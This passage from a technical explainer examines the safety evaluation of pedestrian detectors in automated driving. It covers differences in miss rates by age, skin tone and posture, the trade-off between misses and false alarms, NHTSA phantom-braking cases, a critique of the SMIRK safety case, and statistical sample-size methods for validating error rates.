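Hu and colleagues reply that the human range is only a minimum. Because the system takes over a task from people, it should at least cope with changes that don't affect them. On this view, the difference between people and models is a reason for the test, which is designed to reveal failures on images that people find easy. This is convincing for those images, but the human range sets no requirement where people fail too. On an unlit road, a detector could miss a pedestrian in dark clothing whom most drivers would also miss, and still pass. If the carmaker has promised to cause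 fewer deaths than human drivers, it has to derive a stricter target for such cases from the acceptable risk.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street scenes from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. They labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children, counting only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Every detector missed children more often:

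| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade R-CNN (general-purpose version) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| MGAN (made for pedestrians) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

The data include so few children that their results barely affect the overall miss rate. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.8% of all these pedestrians, only slightly above its rate for adults.

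Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study, focused on methods from before deep learning, in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The ratio is much higher, about 5, for the two most accurate detectors in the table, because they miss few adults but still miss a quarter of the children. These detectors are also several years old, so the miss rates should not be applied to current cars.

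The most likely reason is that children are smaller. In a camera image, a 1.1 m tall child at 32 m appears as tall as a 1.7 m adult at 50 m, and a car travelling at 60 km/h covers that 18 m difference in about a second. A requirement that covers everyone above a certain height in pixels therefore protects children over a shorter distance than adults, so the range target should be in metres and apply to a small child.

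The eight detectors missed more people in every group at night than by day. On average, they missed 19% of adults and 41% of children by day, and 38% of adults and 63% of children at night. They missed 17% of both men and women by day, but 37% of women and 33% of men at night.

Li and colleagues also report that for three of the four detectors made for pedestrians, the difference in miss rate between adults and children was no longer statistically significant in rain. This is weak evidence that rain makes detection fairer, because the average difference was as large as in dry weather and the sample was probably small. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 children.

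The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. The 2019 study *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* found that two general-purpose detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same dataset, BDD100K, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 30% of each group, and the three significant differences all favoured dark-skinned people, by 2 to 4 percentage points. So the earlier finding does not hold for detectors in general.

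Some detectors may still miss people with darker skin more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested the DETR detector on 1,000 images for each skin tone from FACET, a labeled photograph collection. Recall was generally higher for people with lighter skin, but a second measure showed no significant difference. Missing labels add to the uncertainty. In a BDD100K sample described by *InsightBoard* (2026), skin tone was known for only 3,730 people and unknown for 6,614. Annotators can presumably judge skin tone best when people are close and well lit, so the results may not apply to those who are hardest to see.

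Miss rates also vary with posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested newer detectors, including YOLOv12, but did not compare ages or skin tones. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate of their eight detectors was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together, as when someone waits at the kerb. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and someone crossing the road usually appears from the side. Hiding a lower-body joint, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by 21 points, compared with 5 for hiding an eye, ear or nose.

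Extra training can reduce the difference between some groups and increase it between others. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small version of YOLOv12 on pedestrians, the difference for leg position at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the difference between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. The team therefore has to recheck every slice after retraining. It also has to check whether a threshold tuned in one condition suits another.

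### Equal miss rates or a floor for everyone

Li and colleagues measure fairness by the difference between two groups' miss rates, so a fair detector would miss children and adults equally often. Used as a safety target, this measure can favor a detector that misses more children. The difference is 13 percentage points for MGAN and 21 for Cascade R-CNN, so MGAN counts as fairer even though it misses 47% of children and Cascade R-CNN misses 27%. A developer could also remove the difference by making detection worse for adults.

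The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American anti-discrimination law that Li and colleagues mention, has the same weakness. Under this rule, each group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. MGAN passes because it finds 53.5% of children and 66.4% of adults, a ratio of 0.81. Cascade R-CNN fails with a ratio of 0.77, even though it finds 73.4% of children and 94.9% of adults and would therefore be safer for children.

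A floor avoids this by setting a minimum recall the detector must reach for every group, so making detection worse for adults would not help a developer meet it. The floor can also account for risk. If children run into the road more often or are harder to avoid, equal miss rates would still leave them in greater danger, so their floor should be higher.

The argument for equal rates is that a floor allows large differences above it. With a floor of 95%, a detector that found 99.9% of adults and 95% of children would pass, although it missed children 50 times as often. The low miss rate for adults would also suggest that the developer could do more for children. The best solution is probably to make the floor binding and require the developer to report and explain any large difference above it. If a practical measure would make the detector miss fewer children, the ALARP principle already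 requires the developer to take it.

### Different limits for different manoeuvres

How much degradation a car can tolerate also depends on what it is doing. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images directly into a planned path and a written explanation. The study added random noise to 1,996 recorded driving clips and looked for the highest noise level at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its noise-free value.

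For all clips together, the limit was a noise level of 50. This limit was too strict for four of the six scenarios with at least 30 clips. For passing, turning right, stopping at signals and crossing intersections, the model stayed within its margin up to 70, the highest level tested. For lane keeping and following another vehicle, the limit was 50.

The evidence for separate limits is weaker than this suggests. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, the limit of 70 held in 87% of the samples for passing and 98% for turning right, but in only 56% for signals and 58% for intersections. Only 40 clips showed right turns. The overall limit is fragile too. For the clips with a classified scenario, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, just 5 mm above the permitted 2.209 m, so the limit stayed at 50.

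The 15% margin also allows more added error in scenarios where the model was already inaccurate. It allows an extra 20 cm in lane keeping, where the average error without noise was 1.31 m, but 47 cm in right turns, where it was 3.11 m. Three of the four scenarios with the looser limit had the largest errors without noise. A limit in metres, based on the space the car has in each manoeuvre, would be easier to defend.

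Some scenarios that tolerated more noise also had worse failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the cases in which noise changed the model's explanation and sorted them by how far the planned path moved. The two most severe groups contained 11.8% of these cases at signals and 8.8% at intersections, but only 2.9% in lane keeping. A plausible reason is that a wrong decision between stopping and driving on changes the whole path, while an error in lane keeping usually shifts it a little. The groups are based on changes to the path, not collisions, but the difference between scenarios is a good reason to set a separate limit on severe failures before allowing more noise at intersections.

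## Trading missed objects against false alarms

Even with a target for every condition and group, the team has to choose the confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector passes on more boxes, so the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for things that are not pedestrians. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Better training data or a second sensor can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold of a finished detector reduces one only by increasing the other.

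### When braking is worth the risk

Suppose the detector's scores are calibrated, which means that engineers can read them as probabilities. Of all boxes with a score of 0.1, one in ten contains a real pedestrian. Let *p* be this probability, *M* the cost of ignoring a real pedestrian and *F* the cost of braking for nothing. Ignoring the box has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Braking is the better choice if

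*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the car should brake when *p* is above 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. An invented set of 4,700 boxes shows why such a low threshold can make sense:

| Score | Boxes | Real pedestrians | Cost of ignoring them all | Cost of braking for them all |
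| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 89,100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 4,950 | 450 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 980 |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 10 | 990 | 1,990 |

Braking results in a smaller loss than not braking in every row except the last, so the best threshold lies between 0.005 and 0.02, which matches the formula. With a threshold of 0.01, the car misses 10 of the 1,080 pedestrians and brakes unnecessarily 1,630 times. With a threshold of 0.3, it misses 80 and brakes unnecessarily 200 times, and the total loss is about three times as high.

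The rule minimises the total cost, but it doesn't keep either error within a limit. At a threshold of 0.01, 60% of the car's braking in the example is needless, which is more than drivers would tolerate. If the developer has also accepted a limit on unintended braking, such as one per 2 million km, the threshold that minimises the total cost may lead to far more than that. In that case the developer needs a better detector, because no threshold will both minimise the total cost and meet the limit.

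The rule also treats every box as a single decision to brake or not, although a car can wait for the next image. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, the car travels 1.4 m while waiting for one more image. That distance matters little when the pedestrian is 60 m away but a lot when the car has just enough room to stop, so it makes sense to require strong evidence at a distance and less as the remaining room shrinks. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also gave the system time to gather better evidence, but it applied however little time was left.

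### Scores that are not probabilities

Most detectors' scores are not calibrated to the probability that a box contains a real object, because training rewards a network for ranking boxes well. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results showed that the same threshold can be far stricter for one detector than for another. A team can correct the scores after training by measuring, on labelled images, what fraction of the boxes at each score contain real objects.

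This correction is least certain at the low scores where the rule puts the threshold. If a team collects 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.01 and finds that 10 are real, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If a missed object counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should ignore such boxes when the true share is at the lower end of this interval and brake for them when it is at the upper end.

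Calibration also depends on how common pedestrians are. Suppose a team calibrates its scores on images in which 97% of the objects are pedestrians, and the car then drives on a road where only 10% are. Even if pedestrians and other objects each look as they did in the calibration images, an object with a score of 0.9 now has only a 3% probability of being a pedestrian. The overall odds that an object is a pedestrian have fallen by a factor of about 290, which lowers the odds at every score by the same factor.

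A team can avoid calibration by trying several thresholds on labelled data and adding up the errors at each, weighted by their seriousness. In the example of ten pedestrians at the start, a threshold of 0.3 gave three misses and two false alarms, and a threshold of 0.6 gave four misses and one false alarm. If both kinds of error count equally, each threshold totals 5. If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, the totals are 299 and 397, so the lower threshold is better. This method works with any scores, but the team still needs test data with a realistic mix of pedestrians and other objects, and must still decide how much each kind of error counts.

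### Needless braking on American roads

A false alarm might seem like a mere nuisance next to a missed pedestrian. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) has several cases that suggest otherwise:

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 complaints | 47 | investigation widened, April 2024 |
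| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | two crashes prompted the case | 2 | recall, March 2025 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | investigation widened, October 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | recall, May 2026 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | closed, June 2026 |

The Honda investigation covers more than 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. NHTSA linked 93 incidents with injuries to these cars' emergency braking. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a separate investigation of two other Honda models, which covers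 another 295,125 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's case summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), the emergency brakes on Daimler's trucks may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. The summary lists 13 reports with an alleged injury and one with a death, but it also gives the number of deaths as zero. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph. Trucks of the same models with a different braking system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of complaints. Some of the needless braking therefore seems avoidable, unless OnGuard's rate is lower because it also reacts to fewer real hazards. Complaints about false alarms can't show whether it does.

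Robotaxis have no driver who could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. Three rear-end collisions prompted the investigation of Cruise, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, meaning someone with no car body around them, such as a pedestrian or motorcyclist. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2024) gives no further details of the victims. NHTSA investigated Zoox after two crashes that injured motorcyclists. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the software could brake unnecessarily hard when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) adds a second situation, in which a motorcyclist rapidly approaches the car from behind. Braking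 hard at that moment endangers the motorcyclist, so braking meant to protect vulnerable road users can injure them.

Hyundai's recall is a clear example of a developer changing a detector's operating point after sale. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, and it braked earlier than drivers expected. Four cars were hit from behind, allegedly injuring four people. The remedy is software with a different tuning. Hyundai doesn't estimate how many frontal crashes the old tuning prevented or how many more the new one will allow, so readers can't tell from the recall whether the change improves safety overall. Hyundai decided to recall the cars 16 months after it began investigating.

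In the Tesla case, by contrast, owners reported that their cars suddenly slowed down while cruise control or a more advanced assistant was on, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records no collision. The agency closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but noted that this is not a finding that the cars have no defect.

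None of these cases shows the effect of a pedestrian detector alone. Hyundai's software reacted too early to objects that were there, and Cruise's cars, according to its recall, also braked because of wrong predictions about the traffic behind them. The figures also don't support a ranking of the companies, because owners are more likely to report needless braking if it ends in a crash, and the Cruise total includes braking that was justified. The cases do show that needless braking injures people, and the Tesla case suggests that it is much less dangerous when it is brief and the driver can override it.

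### Putting a price on each error

The Cruise figures give a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They show four injuries in 7,632 hard-braking events, or one per 1,908. In the earlier example of a driverless car, half of all sustained misses ended in a crash. If all injuries count equally, a miss is about 950 times as bad as a false alarm, and the car should brake when the probability that an object is present reaches about 0.001.

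This estimate assumes that every hard-braking event was needless, but NHTSA selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, without assessing whether the braking was appropriate. If only a tenth of them were needless and these caused all four injuries, a needless stop would be ten times as dangerous as estimated. The ratio would fall to about 95, and the best threshold would rise tenfold to 0.01. Nobody has published the actual share of needless events.

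Other disagreements are about values. A miss mainly endangers the pedestrian, while a needless stop endangers people in the car and behind it, who don't benefit from the pedestrian's protection. A pedestrian hit at full speed is also more likely to die than a driver in a rear-end collision, so counting all injuries equally understates the harm of a miss. But drivers who are tired of false alarms may switch the system off, leaving everyone without its protection.

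A manufacturer's incentives may differ from the public's interests. Drivers notice needless braking and complain about it, and enough complaints can lead to a recall. But when a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian, the crash may look like any other caused by an inattentive driver, because the driver was supposed to brake anyway. A company that sets its threshold by the complaints it receives will therefore tend to set it too high.

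A car can also reduce the harm from false alarms by reacting in stages. Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a person does 99. Suppose also that gentle braking does a tenth as much harm as emergency braking if nobody is there, and prevents half of the harm if somebody is. The car should then brake gently once the probability that somebody is there reaches 0.002, and brake hard once it reaches 0.018. It would react to weaker evidence than a car that brakes hard at a single threshold of 0.01, but would make fewer needless emergency stops.

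### SMIRK's roads and requirements

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, shows how one team made this choice. Readers can check every step because Borg and colleagues published the system's software, test results and complete safety case, which few carmakers would do.

The ODD limits SMIRK to empty country roads in daylight and assumes clear lane markings, an overhead sun and clean sensors. At most one pedestrian may appear, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures, including one child and one construction worker, and five plain shapes, such as cones and pyramids, that represent everything other than pedestrians.

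Six performance requirements apply once the radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds:

1. The system identifies pedestrians within 80 m "with an accuracy of 93%".
2. It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
3. It raises at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m, or one false alarm in 1,000 images.
4. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image.
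5. It places pedestrians within 80 m no more than 50 cm from their true position.
6. It processes at least ten images a second.

None of these numbers was derived from an acceptable crash rate. The 93% is from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to building safety cases for machine learning. Borg and colleagues write that they then validated the figure empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Earlier research inspired the second and third requirements, and the fourth and fifth are adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues' targets for British crossings.

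The requirements also overlap. If a detector missed 7% of images at random, about 4% of its five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, so it would fail the fourth requirement. To pass, it could miss only about 3.3% of images. The limit of 7% therefore has little effect unless the misses are spread unusually evenly.

### A threshold set by the false alarms

The team trained YOLOv5, a widely used general-purpose detector, on three of the human figures and kept the other five for testing. It then chose a threshold of 0.448 to meet the limit on false alarms on a validation set of 27,843 images. If the score were a calibrated probability, that threshold would be right if a miss were only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The team did not claim any such ratio, and its hazard analysis did not quantify how bad each error would be.

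On new data, the detector alone exceeded the 0.1% limit on false alarms that it had been tuned to meet. It raised false alarms in 0.42% of images in an internal test and 0.21% in the independent verification. The likely cause is that the development data contained only one kind of shape, a cylinder, which appeared in just 0.23% of the images, while the tests used cones, spheres, cubes and pyramids. If the validation set had the same mix, the team had only about 64 images of an object that might be mistaken for a person when it chose the threshold.

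Even 0.21% understates how often the detector raised false alarms when no pedestrian was present. Only 5,880 of the 158,066 verification images within 80 m had no pedestrian. Of the 330 false alarms, 24 were badly placed boxes on real people, so about 306 must have come from those 5,880 images. The detector therefore raised a false alarm in about 5% of them. If half of the test images had contained no pedestrian, its FPPI would have been about 2.6%, or 26 times the limit.

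The first requirement, 93% accuracy, would be impossible to meet on some datasets. Borg and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including those with nobody in them. A perfect detector would therefore score only 96.3% on the verification data, and no detector could have reached 93% if more than 7% of the images had shown no pedestrian.

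### What the filter removed

SMIRK's second network, the filter for unfamiliar inputs, is an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the image around the box and tries to reconstruct it. Because it has learned from the training images, it reconstructs familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK ignores the detection. This is a second threshold, and it also exchanges one error for the other:

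| Verification result | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| FPPI within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The filter rejected every plain shape. The 23 false alarms that remained within 80 m were badly placed boxes on real people, mostly distant children. Borg and colleagues rightly point out that braking for these people would be correct. However, the filter also caused 2,762 additional misses, nine for each false alarm it removed. All of these misses were within 50 m of the car, where a miss is most dangerous.

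Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how often the car meets pedestrians. The filter lost 1.8% of the pedestrians and removed false alarms from 5.2% of the images without a pedestrian. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter reduces the total harm only if fewer than about one in 36 of the objects in the car's path are pedestrians. That may be true on a country road with animals and litter, but the team had no data on it.

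The additional misses were also very unevenly distributed. The verification data contained three human figures, each in about 67,500 images:

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the misses for the child occurred more than 80 m away, outside the range that the requirements cover. The filter rejects unfamiliar inputs, and the construction worker accounts for 92% of the misses it added, presumably because nobody in the training images wore similar clothes.

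Borg and colleagues label the worker's results "male" because he was the only man in the verification data. They call the child the most troublesome case and show that SMIRK still meets its requirements for children. They don't repeat this check for the worker, and SMIRK would fail it. Each pedestrian figure appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 m, so with the filter SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of them, more than the permitted 7%. It also missed 22% of people whose bounding box touched the edge of the image, up from 16% without the filter. A person stepping into the road from the side may first appear there.

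SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so once its filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images contain. This prevents a cone that has already been rejected from triggering the brakes if it looks like a person in a later image. But if the filter rejects a construction worker in the first image, the car won't brake for him at all.

### Ninety-nine per cent in the text, 97% in the test

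The fourth requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain too many misses. The results table instead uses a limit of 3%, with no explanation for the change. The detector alone meets both limits, at 0.13%. With the filter, the share is 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but violates the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

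Neither version meets the requirements as written. The detector alone raises too many false alarms, and with the filter it misses pedestrians in too many sequences. Another pair of thresholds might have met both limits, since the detector alone was well within the limit on misses. The team could have raised the detector's threshold above 0.448 or made the filter reject fewer detections, but the published tables cover only one setting of each.

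The misses also came in groups. With the filter, SMIRK missed 2% of pedestrian images within 80 m. If these misses had been independent, 0.37% of the sequences would have contained two or more of them, about a sixth of the actual share. The limit on sequences revealed this weakness, but SMIRK passed the more lenient version of the limit despite it.

### Two collisions after prompt braking

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape. They chose these from 2,430 and 324 possible combinations, respectively, of factors such as distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it began to brake as soon as the radar indicated that a collision was less than four seconds away, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

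In one of these, the pedestrian starts 20 m ahead and runs towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h). No detector could have prevented this collision, because the car needs 18 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², and the pedestrian runs another 7 m towards it in that time. Such braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 6 m/s, but the recorded impact speed was 15.99 m/s. In the other, the car travels at 11 m/s and the pedestrian walks slowly towards it from 15 m away. The car hit the pedestrian at 3.11 m/s, although braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it with about 5 m to spare.

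Borg and colleagues cite the short starting distances, but these don't explain the impact speeds. The deceleration must have been below 7 m/s², or the brakes must have taken effect after the recorded start of braking. In either case, the detector worked. Both scenarios counted as passed because the test required SMIRK only to start braking, not to avoid the pedestrian.

### Why 93% was easy to meet

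The detector alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m, and the requirement allowed nearly 40 times as many misses. Such a wide margin made the requirement almost useless. When the filter raised the miss rate to 3.2%, about 18 times as high, SMIRK still passed easily. If the limit had been 0.5%, the team would have looked for the cause and found the construction worker.

The system tests can't validate the 93% requirement either. The detector used in those tests found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 m in the verification data, or 98% with the filter, so the tests show at most that a detector this accurate is good enough. To find out whether 93% is enough, the team would have to test the system with a detector that barely meets the requirement, for example by deleting correct detections until 7% are missing.

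The result would depend on which detections the team deleted. At 70 km/h, the car is 78 m from a stationary pedestrian when the radar first raises the alarm. It needs 27 m to stop at 7 m/s², which leaves 2.6 seconds, or 26 images. A single accepted detection in any of them is enough to trigger the brakes in time. If misses were independent, a detector that missed the pedestrian in half of all images would miss them in all 26 only about once in 67 million encounters. If the detector instead missed the same 7% of people in every image, the car would fail to brake for one pedestrian in 14. The 93% figure is therefore much stricter than necessary if misses are independent, and far too lenient if the same people are always missed.

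Borrowing the figure was reasonable for a demonstrator meant to work through a complete safety case, and Borg and colleagues disclose its source. They also warn that a simulator is a poor source of negative examples, because it contains only what somebody adds to it. On a real country road, the detector would encounter signposts, scarecrows and roadside shrines, but the threshold of 0.448 and the filter's 0.004 were chosen without considering such objects.

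## How much test data a claimed accuracy needs

SMIRK's developers verified it on more than 158,000 images within 80 m, but only three human figures appeared in them. The strength of test evidence depends on the number of independent cases, which can be far smaller than the number of images. A few hundred independent cases can confirm an error rate below 1%, but confirming the rates in a driverless car's error budget takes millions.

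### Passing by luck

Suppose a requirement lets a detector miss at most a share *a* of pedestrians, and the team accepts a probability *d* of approving a detector that misses more. As with the track tests, a detector exactly at the limit gets through *n* independent cases without a miss with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The test is long enough if this probability is at most *d*:

(1 − *a*)ⁿ ≤ *d*, so *n* ≥ ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *a*).

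For small *a*, ln(1 − *a*) is almost equal to −*a*. With *d* at 5%, −ln(*d*) is almost exactly 3, so the test needs about 3/*a* cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the detector misses somebody during the test, the team can still confirm the limit, but only with more cases:

| Permitted miss rate | Cases if no miss occurs | Cases if one miss occurs | Cases if two misses occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
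| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

Allowing for one miss lengthens the test by 58%, from 299 cases to 473. The team has to decide in advance how many misses it will allow. If it plans for 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after one miss occurs, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes with a probability of 7.6% instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions in road tests. They describe sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data, but these rarely shorten a test in which nothing goes wrong.

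Good detectors also often fail short tests. A detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. To be likely to pass the shortest test, a detector therefore has to be far better than the requirement.

The amount of test data needed also depends on *d*. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%, which means accepting a 33% chance of approving a system just over the limit. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. For a limit of 1%, 69 cases are enough at 50% confidence, 111 at 67%, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues say that going from 67% to 99% multiplies the number of cases by 4.6, but the factor is about 4.2. Their figure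 would be right for a starting level of 63%.

### Forty frames of the same street

Counting every frame as a separate test case overstates how much evidence a test set provides. Each nuScenes recording, for example, lasts about 20 seconds and has an annotated frame every half-second, which gives about 40 annotated frames. These mostly show the same people in the same light, so detecting one easy pedestrian 40 times is little better evidence than detecting them once.

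As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per recording and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same recording. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from 150 recordings. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 294 independent frames, slightly too few to confirm a limit of 1%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 150. Patel and Jung (2026) say in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that even 150 may be too many, because some recordings come from the same drive and share the car, the day and the weather.

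Researchers differ widely on how far apart two frames have to be to count as independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, assume that little correlation remains once the car has driven 10 m. At 50 km/h, a 20-second recording would then contain about 28 independent cases. Patel and Jung count the whole recording as one case unless somebody shows that the frames are independent. The stricter count seems safer for missed pedestrians, since a detector that misses someone in an unusual coat may well miss them again 10 m further on.

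Dependence between frames also undermines the separation of training and test data. If a team assigns frames at random, two frames taken half a second apart can end up in different sets, and the detector is then tested on a picture almost identical to one it was trained on. Assigning each recording as a whole to one set avoids this.

### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

The formula above assumes that the team tests one detector with one threshold. If it tries 100 thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, it gives luck 100 chances. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that accounts for this:

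1. The team lists the candidate thresholds and sets *a* and *d* before looking at the data.
2. For each candidate, it calculates a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were above *a*. With no errors in *n* cases, the p-value is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure formula.
3. It corrects for the number of candidates. The simplest way is to divide *d* by that number, which for 100 candidates and a limit of 1% raises the minimum from 299 cases to 757. Alternatively, the team can check the candidates in an order fixed in advance, starting with the most promising, and stop at the first failure. It then needs no division.

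With probability at least 1 − *d*, every threshold that passes has a true error rate below *a*. This holds for any model, because the procedure may approve no threshold if the model is bad. But the test cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the detector will later process.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the procedure to a detector of everyday objects, setting three thresholds at once. They required, with 90% confidence, an average recall of at least 50%, an average IoU of at least 50%, and suggested classes that included the correct one for at least 75% of detections. These limits are far too loose for a car, but the experiment shows that the method can control several kinds of error together.

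### What happens to a threshold in rain

Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen this way still meets its target when conditions change. They trained four copies of PointPillars, the lidar detector from the Karlsruhe case study, and kept a detection of a car only if at least three copies agreed on it. Each detection got an uncertainty score, based either on how much the copies' boxes differed or on how uncertain their predictions were that an object was there. The system rejected detections whose score was above a threshold.

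The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. If the system accepts four detections in a frame and one is wrong, that frame counts as 25%. A frame with no accepted detections counts as 0%, so a system can meet the target by rejecting almost everything.

Patel and Jung chose thresholds with Learn then Test in one condition and used them unchanged in another. They switched between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. There were three possible outcomes:

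- *Applicable:* the whole interval lies within the limit, so the data show that the target is met.
- *Not applicable:* the whole interval lies above the limit, so the data show that it is not met.
- *Not determined:* the interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

With a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent cases, and testing it takes at least another 368. Testing takes more cases because each end of the interval gets only half of the 5% error probability.

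When Patel and Jung counted frames as independent cases, 168 of 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted recordings instead, only 5 received either label, all of them "applicable" at an exploratory limit of 10%. There were too few recordings to settle the rest. nuScenes supplied about 67 for each test, which could confirm only limits above 5.4% even with no wrong detections. At most 12 of these showed rain, too few to confirm a limit below 26%. The 240 outcomes are also not separate experiments, because they include five random divisions of the same recordings.

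The results by frame are still a useful warning, because the system met its target by withholding from the planner most of the real cars it had found. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds judged applicable kept at most 29% of the correct detections. On nuScenes, the four copies together had found only 40% of the annotated cars, so keeping 29% of those would leave about 12% of all annotated cars. Thresholds chosen in the same condition did hardly better, keeping a median of at most 33% of the correct detections.

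Developers often judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In rain it rose slightly, although the threshold no longer met its limit:

| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
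| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

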